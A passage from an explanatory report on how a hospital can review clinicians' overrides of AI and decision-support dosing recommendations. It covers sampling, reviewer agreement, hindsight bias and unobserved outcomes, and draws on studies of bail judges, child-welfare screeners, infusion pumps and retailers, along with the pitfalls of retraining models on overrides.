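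These studies cover older alerts that follow fixed rules. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 test of an AI tool, gives a less favorable picture of overrides. Clinicians made a diagnosis from images taken inside the ear, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the AI's recommendation in 395 of these cases and were right in 95.9% of them. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 31.7%. Junior residents did worst, giving the correct diagnosis in 8 of their 48 rejections.

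However, the clinicians in that test saw only images. A doctor on a ward can also examine the patient, ask about falls and telephone the family. Overrides based on such information may well be better than those in the test.

The ear study also shows why it is useful to record the clinician's first opinion. After seeing the AI's recommendation, clinicians corrected 384 initial errors but abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. In 33 of those 46 cases the AI had agreed with their first diagnosis, so they can't have been deferring to it. These changes would not appear in a log with only the recommendation and the final decision. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, therefore advises recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision. The hospital could do this for a small random share of orders by asking for the intended dose before the recommendation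 appears.

### A review procedure

Nobody at the hospital has time to review 10,000 decisions a month, so the pharmacist should draw two random samples of 150 cases each, one of overrides and one of acceptances. A single random sample of 300 would contain only about 36 overrides, too few to learn much from.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* is a useful model because it sampled both groups, with 200 overridden alerts and 182 others. Many physicians who had apparently followed an alert later placed the original order again. The researchers counted this as an override if the same patient received the identical prescription within 48 hours. The hospital should run the same check before it draws its samples, or it will count some overrides as acceptances. Only 7.3% of the alerts in the study were clinically relevant, but the researchers had deliberately chosen alerts that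 physicians often overrode.

A staff member who won't be judging the cases then prepares the files. Each file should contain what the operator could see, the recommendation, the decision and any reason given at the time. The preparer removes the operator code, the outcome and anything added to the patient's record after the decision.

Reviewers should judge both whether the recommendation was right for the patient and whether the operator's decision was right. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) assessed whether the software at a Saudi hospital should have displayed an alert and whether the override was appropriate. The answers can differ. A warning that two drugs interact may be correct, and the doctor may still be right to prescribe both because the patient needs them and she has ordered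 the blood tests that make the combination safe. Ideally, reviewers judge the recommendation before they learn what the operator did.

The hospital should write the criteria before the review starts, because they can determine the result. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) examined 93 overrides in intensive care for which prescribers had given an inaccurate warning as the reason. Its reviewers judged 40 of the 48 allergy overrides appropriate, but none of the 15 overrides of interaction alerts. They counted an interaction override as inappropriate if the combination put the patient at risk of the harm in question, however rare that harm was. Doctors may have relied on the close monitoring in intensive care, and reviewers who weighed benefit against risk might have approved some of the same decisions. A report that 60% of overrides were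 appropriate should therefore include the criteria.

Two reviewers should judge each case independently, with a third to settle disagreements. In the intensive care study, the first two agreed 94% of the time. Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance, so researchers usually also report *kappa*, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance. It is 0 if reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. The study's kappa was 0.87, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 54% of cases. Actual agreement was 40 percentage points higher, out of a possible 46, and 40 divided by 46 is 0.87.

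Kappa matters most for the acceptances, where nearly every verdict will be the same. If each reviewer finds fault with 4% of acceptances, they will agree about 92% of the time even if they pick the faulty ones at random. Agreement of 94% would then give a kappa of only about 0.2, and the hospital would need to clarify its criteria and retrain its reviewers. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found much higher kappas, between 0.79 and 0.97, across 23 studies of overridden alerts. The share of appropriate overrides in those studies ranged from 29% to 100%, so reviewers who agree closely within one hospital may still apply different standards from reviewers elsewhere.

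Good agreement doesn't show that the reviewers are right, since both may lack the same fact. The intensive care researchers acknowledged that they might not have known everything the prescriber had considered, and that an interview could have revealed it. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, avoided some of this problem by watching prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital and interviewing them afterwards. The prescribers overrode 69% of 199 alerts. This method is too slow for 300 cases a month, but the hospital could use it for a few puzzling ones, if someone other than the reviewers contacted the clinician.

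Reviewers should record any failure to do promised monitoring separately from their verdict on the override. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, prescribers said they would monitor the patient in 121 of the appropriate overrides, but the patients' records showed that they did so in only 43.

### Hindsight bias

The reviewers shouldn't see the outcome because it would distort their judgement of the decision. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once you know it happened. The psychologist Fischhoff called it the "knew-it-all-along" effect, according to *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations*. A reviewer who knows a patient had a clot may feel that the doctor should have seen it coming when she halved the blood thinner. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate a decision by its result. A reviewer may accept that nobody could have foreseen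 the clot and still give the doctor a lower mark because of it.

*Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* reports an experiment with 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners in the Netherlands. Each supervisor read six short cases in which a trainee had to make a diagnosis from ambiguous signs. Each case had two versions that differed only in a final sentence giving a good or a bad outcome, and the researchers assigned the versions at random. On a scale of 1 to 10, where 5 or below meant insufficient performance, the supervisors gave the trainees an average of 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. The supervisors also wrote more negative feedback after bad outcomes.

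*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit* found both biases among physicians who judged acute care, and suggests that they may be stronger in real reviews than in short written cases. With a full patient record, a reviewer who knows the outcome can search for early signs of it, such as a change in a heart tracing that seemed unremarkable on the day. Only one participant had experience of disciplinary committees, so the study couldn't test whether such experience protects against bias.

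If the hospital only reviews cases in which somebody came to harm, the reviewers will guess the outcome even if it has been deleted from the file. Choosing cases at random avoids this. If the hospital also wants to study harmful cases, it can mix them with similar cases that ended well and not tell the reviewers which are which.

### The missing outcome

Counting patient outcomes can't replace reviewers, because the log contains only the result of the option the operator chose. The frail patient who received half the recommended dose had neither a bleed nor a clot, but she might have done just as well on the full dose, or she might have bled to death.

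Comparing outcomes after overrides and acceptances doesn't show whether the overrides were right, even in large groups, because doctors may override mainly for frail patients, who would bleed more often whatever the dose. Suppose that 4% of patients bleed after an override and 2% after an acceptance. If 8% of the override group would have bled on the recommended dose, the overrides halved their risk.

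The problem is even worse in decisions about bail. American judges often receive a computer-generated score that predicts whether a defendant, if released before trial, will miss a court date or be arrested again. A defendant can do neither if the judge overrides a recommendation to release and orders detention. The override therefore always appears to have prevented misconduct, even if the defendant would have come to court and stayed out of trouble.

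Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, show how much the results depend on these unseen outcomes. They examined what share of 62 bail judges made worse decisions than the algorithm would have made alone. The answer ranged from 0% to 98% under the two extreme assumptions, that every detained defendant would have misbehaved or that none would have.

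Reviewers can avoid the problem by judging each decision against criteria instead of by its result, but their judgments will then be only as good as the criteria. If the hospital's dosing guideline ignores frailty, and the supplier built the same guideline into the software, reviewers who follow it will mark the doctor's override as inappropriate. The pharmacist should look closely at any rule that experienced clinicians keep overriding even after reviewers advise them not to.

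### What the hospital's sample shows

Suppose the reviewers find that 90 of the 150 sampled overrides (60%) were appropriate and 6 of the 150 sampled acceptances (4%) were wrong. At those rates, about 720 of the 1,200 overrides a month are appropriate and 480 are inappropriate, and about 352 of the 8,800 acceptances are wrong. To keep the sums simple, assume that the recommendation was wrong in every appropriate override and right in every inappropriate one.

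| Estimated decisions per month | Recommendation wrong | Recommendation right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 720 | 480 | 1,200 |
| Accepted | 352 | 8,448 | 8,800 |
| Total | 1,072 | 8,928 | 10,000 |

Operators caught 720 of the system's about 1,072 wrong recommendations, or about 67%. The hospital could not have calculated this share without the sample of accepted recommendations.

The table also allows a rough estimate of whether overriding helped. If each appropriate override replaced a wrong dose with a right one, and each inappropriate override did the opposite, clinicians corrected 720 errors and introduced 480. The hospital ended the month with 832 wrong decisions instead of the 1,072 it would have had with no overrides. This count treats all errors as equal, though. If most of the 480 were slightly low doses of a mild painkiller and most of the 720 would have been overdoses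 of a blood thinner, the count greatly understates the benefit of overriding.

These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) for 6 wrong cases in 150 runs from roughly 1.8% to 8.5%, so there could be between about 160 and 750 wrong acceptances a month, with a catch rate between about 82% and 49%. The 60% from the sample of overrides could reflect a true figure between 52% and 67%, so the net benefit of overriding could be between 50 and 420 corrected decisions a month.

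The hospital can narrow these ranges by reviewing more cases. With 24 wrong cases in a sample of 600 acceptances, the estimate would still be 4%, but the range would shrink to between 2.7% and 5.9%. The hospital could reach 600 by combining four months of reviews, if the system and the criteria stayed the same. A drop in the catch rate from 67% one month to 60% the next is not enough to conclude that clinicians have become less careful.

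### Why ranking individuals misleads

The manager may now want to know which clinicians made the 480 inappropriate overrides. With 40 recommendations per clinician, a ranking by override rate will be easy to produce but will largely reflect chance.

Suppose that all 250 clinicians are identical, and that each receives 40 recommendations a month and has a 12% chance of overriding any one of them. They will average 4.8 overrides a month, but individual counts will vary by chance. Under the *binomial distribution*, which describes this variation, each clinician has about a 4.4% chance of reaching 9 or more overrides, so about 11 of the 250 will do so. Their override rates will be at least 22.5%, nearly double the average, and a manager who flags them will be flagging people who are no different from their colleagues. About 10 other clinicians will have overridden once or not at all.

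If the manager repeats the exercise the following month, another 11 or so names will appear, but each of the original 11 has only a 4.4% chance of being among them, so most likely none or one will reappear. Repeating the exercise is a useful test of any ranking, because if the names at the top keep changing, the ranking mostly reflects chance.

Researchers have met the same difficulty in ranking hospitals. *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review* compares a scheme for reviewing about 13 deaths per hospital to tossing a coin 13 times, where one person may get ten heads and another six by chance. *Reproducibility of Hospital Rankings* found that hospitals change category more often on a second ranking when there are more categories. Dividing clinicians into ten bands would therefore be less reliable than picking out only the extremes.

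Ranking clinicians by the quality of their overrides leaves even fewer cases to judge each clinician on, though it sounds fairer. If each clinician overrides five times a month and every override has a 60% chance of being appropriate, about 22 of the 250 clinicians will have no more than one appropriate override that month, purely by chance. The ranking would also require the hospital to review every override instead of 150.

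Rare errors need the most data. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* calculated how many mammograms a doctor must read before others can be confident that the doctor's performance is adequate. For a doctor at the benchmark median, 120 were enough to judge the rate of recalls for further tests, but judging the rate of cancer detection took 2,770, because few of the women have cancer. The figures don't carry over directly to drug doses, but at 40 recommendations a month a clinician would need three months to reach 120 and almost six years to reach 2,770. By then the hospital would have changed the dosing rules several times. A clinician may not receive even 120 alerts of a single type. In the study of drugs that can damage the kidneys, 93% of prescribers received 20 alerts or fewer in three years.

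More data would reduce the role of chance, but it wouldn't remove differences in *case mix*, the kinds of patients and recommendations each clinician deals with. Suppose two doctors each override ten alerts, and both match the averages in the 2013 outpatient study, where 12% of renal overrides and 92% of allergy overrides were appropriate. The first works with kidney patients and overrides eight renal alerts and two allergy alerts, while the second overrides two renal alerts and eight allergy alerts. On average, 28% of the first doctor's overrides and 76% of the second's will be appropriate, although they are equally good at handling each type of alert.

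Case mix may also explain a gender difference in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, where reviewers judged 76% of female prescribers' overrides appropriate but only 56% of male prescribers'. The researchers did not adjust this comparison for the drugs involved. One of the most common alerts was for patients taking an erectile dysfunction drug with a drug often used for prostate problems. Under the criteria, some of these combinations were inappropriate because they can make blood pressure fall sharply. If male prescribers had more male patients, they would have seen this alert more often.

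Some AI tools can give different recommendations for the same patient. The review of thyroid diagnosis describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI model's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% across operators, because the angle and pressure of the probe change the image. An operator who got two good recommendations out of five had more reason to override than one who got five. The quality of the scan may reflect the operator's skill, but scanning well is a different skill from knowing when to override.

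The hospital can reduce these distortions by comparing clinicians only on the same rule and for similar patients. But this divides 40 recommendations a month into smaller groups, so chance has a larger effect on each clinician's override rate. Targets for individual override rates have the same problem.

### What studies of judges and child-welfare screeners found

Some people may still be better at overriding than others. Angelova and colleagues found large and lasting differences between bail judges, but the study used data that few hospitals could match.

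They studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and releasing 54% of those it recommended detaining. The setting had two advantages for research. Among defendants arrested at the same time and place, the court's rota assigned judges to cases almost at random, so the mix of cases differed little between judges. The law also gave the judges one measurable goal, to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low.

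To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 12 of the 80 misbehave, a misconduct rate of 15%. The comparison requires an estimate of how many would have misbehaved if the court had instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. The judge detained some of those 80, so their outcomes are missing. But other judges saw similar defendants and released nearly all of those with low scores. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate what would have happened if everyone below a given score had gone free.

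The researchers estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges appeared to do worse than random choice, although the margin of error is wide. The researchers also estimated that 14.7% of defendants would have misbehaved if the court had released everybody, compared with 15.9% of those the judges chose to release.

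The differences between judges persisted. For the 54 judges with at least 100 cases in each half of the period, the researchers used performance in the first half to predict performance in the second. The correlation was 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. If the judges had differed only by luck, like the 250 identical clinicians, it would have been about zero.

Neither a judge's override rate nor years of experience predicted skill. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant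 had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

The study's main weakness is that it relies on extrapolating to outcomes that nobody observed. The researchers extrapolated in several other ways and got similar results. They also tested whether the apparently weaker judges were pursuing a different aim, such as preventing violent crime or treating racial groups more equally, and found little sign of it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that 62 judges is a small sample and regards the evidence that the best judges are better at picking out relevant information as suggestive.

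Research on child welfare is more encouraging about human overrides. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline screeners use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. The missing outcome was not an obstacle, because the researchers could identify a wrong score without knowing what later happened to the child. But many of the errors were small, and the finding concerns the screeners as a group, so it provides much less evidence about individuals.

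*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 reports in another American child-protection agency. Teams of about five workers could consult a risk score for some families and not for others. Injury-related hospital admissions were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score. Hospital records covered children whether or not anyone had investigated their families, so the researchers didn't have to guess outcomes for cases the teams had rejected. They also estimated that teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, the reverse of the average result for the judges. This estimate is less certain than the trial result, because the algorithm didn't decide any cases alone. Because team membership changed from day to day, the results don't show which workers had good judgement.

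Studies comparing individual screeners haven't established who overrides well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that screeners with different amounts of experience differed in how closely they followed the score, but how often a screener departs from the score doesn't establish whether those departures were right. Allegheny County's own evaluation (2019) compared 11 screeners who handled many calls, but it probably had too few cases to compare subgroups. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) used a much larger dataset of more than 200,000 allegations and the near-random assignment of screeners, but it studied racial disparities rather than overrides.

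The judges in the bail study heard an average of 611 cases each, and a clinician at the fictional hospital would receive that many recommendations in about 15 months. The bigger obstacles are that the hospital assigns patients by ward and specialty instead of by chance, and that it has no single measure of success like the judges' misconduct rate, because a dose has to balance several risks at once. The bail study had both chance assignment and a single measure, but Angelova and colleagues still describe their estimates for single judges as generally too imprecise to identify how well a particular judge performed.

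## Using the findings to change the system

Once the reviewers have judged a sample of overrides, the pharmacist has to decide what to change. She should sort the cases by rule, since one rule may be wrong while another is sound but badly displayed. She can then use the reviewers' verdicts on the recommendation and on the operator's decision to narrow the options.

| What the reviewed cases show | Likely decision |
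|---|---|
| The recommendation was wrong because the system lacked or misread the same fact each time | Correct the rule or model |
| The alert was irrelevant to an identifiable group of patients or staff | Narrow the alert, or remove it if it helps nobody |
| The recommendation was right, but operators missed it or couldn't act on it from the screen | Change the interface |
| The recommendation was right and clear, but operators didn't know why it mattered | Train operators |
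| Operators skipped a check when they had time for it | Restrict the bypass, after finding out why they used it |
| Operators were usually right, for reasons no software could know | Leave things alone |

### Repairing and retiring alerts

Operators' complaints are a good way to find broken rules. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, read samples of the comments that clinicians at Partners HealthCare in Boston had typed when overriding alerts. Of the 120 rules with at least ten comments, they classed 62 as broken and another 13 as open to improvement. These 75 rules were more than a quarter of the 282 active at the time. The researchers classed a rule as broken if it misfired even once, so the count doesn't show how often each rule misfired.

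One of the broken rules was meant to warn about patients on digoxin, a heart drug, if their potassium was low or nobody had tested it recently. It also fired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. Clinicians had pointed out in their comments that the potassium was fine. After the hospital group corrected the rule, it fired 474 times a week, down from 977.

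Comment frequency was a poor guide to which rules were faulty. When Aaron and colleagues ranked the rules by how often their alerts drew a comment, only 8 of the top 20 had a fault, fewer than the 12 or so expected from a random pick. When they ranked the rules by the share of comments with annoyed words or punctuation, 16 of the top 20 had a fault. The comments averaged only 25 characters, so Partners decided to have staff read all of them every day.

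Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville asked clinicians to do the repairs as well. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes its Clickbusters programme, which recruited 24 volunteers to investigate alerts of their choice. They checked the logic and the override data, read comments, looked at individual cases and consulted the clinical evidence. Some faults were obvious once someone looked. According to the center's *Clickbusters program takes on EHR alert fatigue* (2020), one alert prompted anaesthetists to counsel patients about weight loss while the patients were unconscious in the operating theatre.

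The volunteers reviewed 84 alerts, modified 42, turned off 10 and left 32 as they were. The programme removed about 71,000 of 488,000 weekly firings, after adjusting for changes in alerts that nobody had modified. However, one unnecessary alert accounted for more than half of the reduction. Fewer than 43,000 of the original firings had interrupted anyone, which means many of the removed firings can't have taken up much of a clinician's time. McCoy and colleagues counted alerts and did not measure the effect on patients.

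### Alerts that everyone overrides

At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, clinicians overrode all 42,195 kidney-related drug alerts in a year, according to EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates*. Most of the alerts advised a different dose and the rest advised avoiding the drug. Reviewers examined a random sample of 300 of each kind. They judged that the software should have displayed only 12.5% of the dose alerts, and that clinicians were right to override 90.5% of them. For the alerts that advised avoiding the drug, the figures were 29.6% and 76.5%.

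At those rates, about 6,100 of the year's alerts were appropriate, and clinicians wrongly overrode about 4,700, which weakens the apparently strong case for removing the alerts. The researchers also identified five cases in which a drug harmed a patient, four of them after an inappropriate override. Turning the alerts off would have changed little at first, because nobody was following them, but the hospital would have lost the chance to make those 6,100 warnings useful.

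The researchers suspected that the design was at fault. The software didn't calculate the patient's kidney function, adjust the dose or suggest another drug. The hospital's IT team later changed the threshold to reduce the number of alerts, but EHRIntelligence gives no figures for the effect. But *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and Slight, 2018), the three-year review mentioned earlier, found that most overrides of kidney alerts were inappropriate, which suggests that the alerts were often right. A hospital therefore can't assume that another hospital's findings about the same type of alert apply to its own.

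The pharmacist should also check what happened to the order later. HealthExec's *JAMIA: High alert overrides, low adherence hinder CDS success* describes a review of 487 alerts about patients with acute kidney injury. Clinicians initially overrode 82% of the alerts, but they changed or stopped 47% of the drugs within 24 hours. Some of them would have done so without an alert. Even so, the 82% override rate is a poor measure of how many clinicians agreed with the advice.

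If the advice is sound, the system may need only a better screen. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* compared a redesigned alert with a commercial one in a trial. Both alerts suggested a beta blocker, a type of heart drug. Clinicians engaged with 62% of the redesigned alerts instead of dismissing them outright, compared with 28% of the commercial ones. They prescribed the drug after 14% of the redesigned alerts and none of the commercial ones.

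Training makes sense when operators misunderstand a warning that is correct and clear. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, 40 of 584 prescribers triggered almost half of the kidney alerts and overrode about 90% of them, and reviewers considered most of the sampled overrides inappropriate. A short session for the clinics that prescribe these drugs most would reach many of these prescribers without ranking anybody. The pharmacist should first ask a few of them why they override, because training won't help if they already know the risk and distrust the alert.

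### How to avoid removing the warning that matters

People may override an alert nearly every time and still rely on it to catch an occasional serious mistake. Smart infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, provide good data on this. The pumps compare the programmed dose with limits in a *drug library* that the hospital maintains. A nurse can override a *soft limit* but not a *hard limit*.

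*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions recorded between 2014 and 2020. The researchers work for Baxter, a pump manufacturer. Clinicians overrode 96.4% of the alerts they could override, but the other 3.6% still led them to reprogram the pump about 136,000 times. The data don't show how many of those changes prevented harm.

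Pumps catch some very large errors. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports that staff in a neonatal intensive care unit overrode 79% of soft-limit alerts but reprogrammed or cancelled 2,093 infusions after a soft-limit alert. Hard limits blocked another 160 attempts, including some at doses between 7 and 29 times the maximum.

Hospitals can reduce pump alerts by revising the limits that trigger them. IVTeam's *How to manage smart infusion pump drug libraries* describes several health systems in which pharmacists, nurses and engineers agreed on a shared way to review alerts and limits. Alerts per pump fell by half over four years. *Optimizing the use of dose error reduction software on intravenous infusion pumps* (Hughes, Cole and Tims, 2024) reports that, at a children's hospital where staff often ran pumps outside the drug library, updating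 the library did more than any other measure to reduce alerts and bring staff back to using it. Limits that are too strict can therefore leave patients with less protection if staff bypass the checks to avoid alerts.

Before removing an alert, the hospital needs to look for the rare cases in which the alert was right. Suppose an alert is right one time in 200 and prevents a fatal overdose when it is. A reviewer who reads 150 randomly chosen overrides has a 47% chance of finding no such case. The pharmacist should therefore also search incident reports and the orders that doctors changed after the alert appeared.

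Reviewers can turn their findings into test cases. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes how researchers used a hospital's own error reports to test proposed pump limits before its neonatal unit adopted them. If a new limit would let a known tenfold error through, the hospital should tighten it or add a hard limit.

After the change, the old rule should keep running silently for a few months. Whenever it would have fired for a very high dose, the software should notify a pharmacist, who can phone the ward, so that no patient is harmed for the sake of the test. McCoy and colleagues recommend trying a change on a small group first and keeping the previous version so that staff can restore it. The best result is often a narrower alert that fires only for the most dangerous doses. Clinicians may accept some false alarms from such an alert. One clinician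 interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said some false alarms were acceptable for more serious risks.

These checks cover only alerts that somebody proposes to remove. A rule can also stop firing by accident, after a software upgrade or a change to a drug code. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found such failures particularly hard to detect. Nobody can override an alert that never appears, so the override log does not record the fault. The hospital should also run its test cases after every upgrade.

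### Restricting a bypass

Many hospital wards keep drugs in locked dispensing cabinets, which normally release a drug only after a pharmacist has reviewed the order. In an emergency, a nurse can override the cabinet and take the drug without waiting for that review. This saves time but removes a safety check. One such override figured in the criminal prosecution of an American nurse.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires them to review whether overrides of automated dispensing devices are appropriate, according to Drug Topics' *Toolkit to Evaluates Automated Dispensing Station Overrides*. The reviews can show that staff use overrides for convenience. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a study of a children's emergency department in which many overrides were not for emergencies and could have been avoided. One remedy is to shorten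 the list of drugs that nurses can take by override. *Assessing and monitoring override medications in automated dispensing devices* (Kowiatek, Weber and Skledar, 2006) describes how an expert panel revised such a list after investigators examined which drugs staff took by override and how often.

*Lean Six Sigma Reduces Risk of Medication Errors* (American Hospital Association, 2016) describes a small hospital that cut its cabinet overrides by 53%, to 2.8 a day. This would mean an equal reduction in the risk of error, as the title implies, only if the overrides that disappeared were as dangerous as those that remained and no patient waited too long for a drug.

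Nurses can often say in advance where a restriction would cause delays. American Nurse describes a hospital system that held focus groups before it required nurses to type five characters to search for a drug during an override. Some nurses said they used overrides to prepare for new admissions and feared the change would cause delays. If nurses use overrides because a pharmacist takes 40 minutes to review an order at night, the hospital should fix that delay before it restricts the cabinet.

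A hard limit is justified when no plausible patient needs the dose it blocks. One American health system added hard limits for vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, to its pumps. Afterwards, the share of alerts that prevented an error rose from 23% to 37%, and the average excess over the soft limit fell from 188% to 95%. Other changes over the same period may have contributed.

### Experiments on when to allow discretion

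Companies can test the value of overrides more directly than hospitals can, because they can ignore a random share of overrides without endangering anybody. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes such a test at an American car-parts retailer. An algorithm flagged slow-selling products for removal from stores, and the company's buyers rejected more than half of its choices. For 12 months, some stores followed the buyers' overrides while a random selection of others followed the algorithm.

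Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The researchers attribute the gain to buyers hearing from suppliers about early demand, while the algorithm has no sales history for new products. They suggest letting buyers choose which products to stock and having the algorithm distribute them among stores.

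At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets discounts and managers can increase them. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments run there by four researchers, three of whom worked for the company. The researchers scored each override by the difference between the profit margin that the company's software predicted at the manager's price and the margin it predicted at the algorithm's price.

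The first experiment covered only overrides in the worse-scoring half. Blocking them for 15 days raised profit on the affected products by 237%, probably such a large increase because those profits were close to zero to begin with. The second experiment blocked all overrides in a random part of the whole range for 13 days. Revenue on the products that managers had wanted to discount fell by 38%, with no clear change in profit on average. The effect on profit differed between the two halves, however, and blocking the better-scoring overrides reduced it.

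Huelden and colleagues therefore propose blocking overrides with poor scores and allowing the rest. They think managers contribute knowledge of fashion trends but lose money by setting the same discount in every country. The experiments were too short to show whether the blocked discounts would have prevented unsold stock at the end of the season.

Both companies compared products to learn where overrides helped, and didn't have to rank managers. The hospital could similarly allow doctors wide discretion for patients whose frailty the system can't measure, and require a second opinion for a few doses that reviewers almost never find justified. It shouldn't block doctors' overrides at random, but it could show a new alert on only some wards.

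### The hazards of retraining on overrides

If the dosing system uses a machine-learning model, the supplier may want to retrain it on the clinicians' decisions. This takes little work because every final order can serve as an example of the right answer, but many of those orders are wrong.

On the earlier estimates, clinicians correctly override 720 wrong recommendations a month, wrongly override 480 sound ones and accept 352 wrong ones. A model that copied their final orders perfectly would reproduce the 720 corrections, the 480 new errors and the 352 unnoticed errors. It would make 832 mistakes a month instead of the current system's 1,072, so the supplier could truthfully report an improvement even though 480 patients would now get a bad recommendation instead of a sound one. Training only on overrides wouldn't solve the problem, because the model would learn nothing about the 352 unnoticed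 errors.

Building a model to copy people's decisions sometimes works. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023) built models of individual salespeople from their past pricing decisions. Huelden and colleagues report that the models' recommendations raised profits in a field experiment. A model can apply a person's usual judgement without the lapses that happen when the person is busy. But it will also repeat any mistake the person makes regularly, such as always giving too little of a drug.

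The override rate can't reveal a mistake that the model shares with clinicians. A model trained to predict what clinicians will order will recommend doses they accept, whether or not the doses are right. Each accepted dose then becomes an example in the next round of training, and the shared mistake gets harder to notice.

The supplier should instead test the new model on cases that reviewers have judged independently, including acceptances, and keep those cases out of the training data. With 300 reviewed cases a month, the hospital probably has too few to train a model but enough to find large faults. If the reviews show that the model doesn't account for frailty, the supplier can add that information directly.

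A study in Alibaba's warehouses shows a safer way to learn from overrides. An algorithm told workers which box to use, and they sometimes switched to a larger one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, distinguished cases in which workers knew something the algorithm didn't from those in which they found the instructions too hard to follow. They trained a model to predict when workers would switch, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised experiment, switching fell from 29.5% to 23.8% of the targeted packages, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The drop in packing time matters more, because it shows that the new instructions improved the work as well as matching what workers would have done anyway. Mistakes also matter less here than in drug dosing, because a slightly oversized box does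 little harm.

### Telling operators what changed

The pharmacist should tell clinicians about each change, with the reason and the date it took effect. The pharmacist should check that date first, because a new drug library can take days or weeks to reach every pump in a hospital, and nurses who still see the old alert may conclude that nobody listened. Clinicians should also hear when the hospital decides against a change. A doctor who complained about an alert may accept the decision to keep it if she learns that it stopped two overdoses last year.

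Replies shouldn't identify the person who commented. Vanderbilt's method includes emailing the people who receive an alert most often, which requires their names. The fictional hospital's software could deliver a message to operator K417 without revealing the operator's identity to the pharmacist, and a monthly notice could describe the frailty correction without mentioning the doctor who prompted it.

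There is little evidence that such feedback keeps records honest. Aaron and colleagues expect people to comment more if they have a proper channel, and McCoy and colleagues report greater engagement among users, but neither team tested whether the reasons in the log became more truthful. The hospital could test this by sending replies to half of its wards, chosen at random, for six months. It could then compare how often doctors who select "will monitor" go on to order the test, which would be a better measure of honesty than the number of comments, though that would be easy to compare too.

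## How override records are used against staff, and how staff respond

Telling doctors what changed may encourage them to give honest reasons, but probably not if their managers use the same log to judge them. A log can lead to a sanction in several ways. Managers may set a target for how often staff must agree with the system, or put each person's overrides on a dashboard and discuss them at an appraisal. They may also ignore the names in the log until somebody dies and an investigator looks up who overrode what.

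What staff have to fear depends on how the records are used. Under an override target, every override counts against the operator, even a correct one. After an accident, only the overrides that ended badly matter, but the operator may lose their career or face trial. A dashboard is usually milder than either, and its effect depends on how the manager uses it.

### A target for agreement with the algorithm

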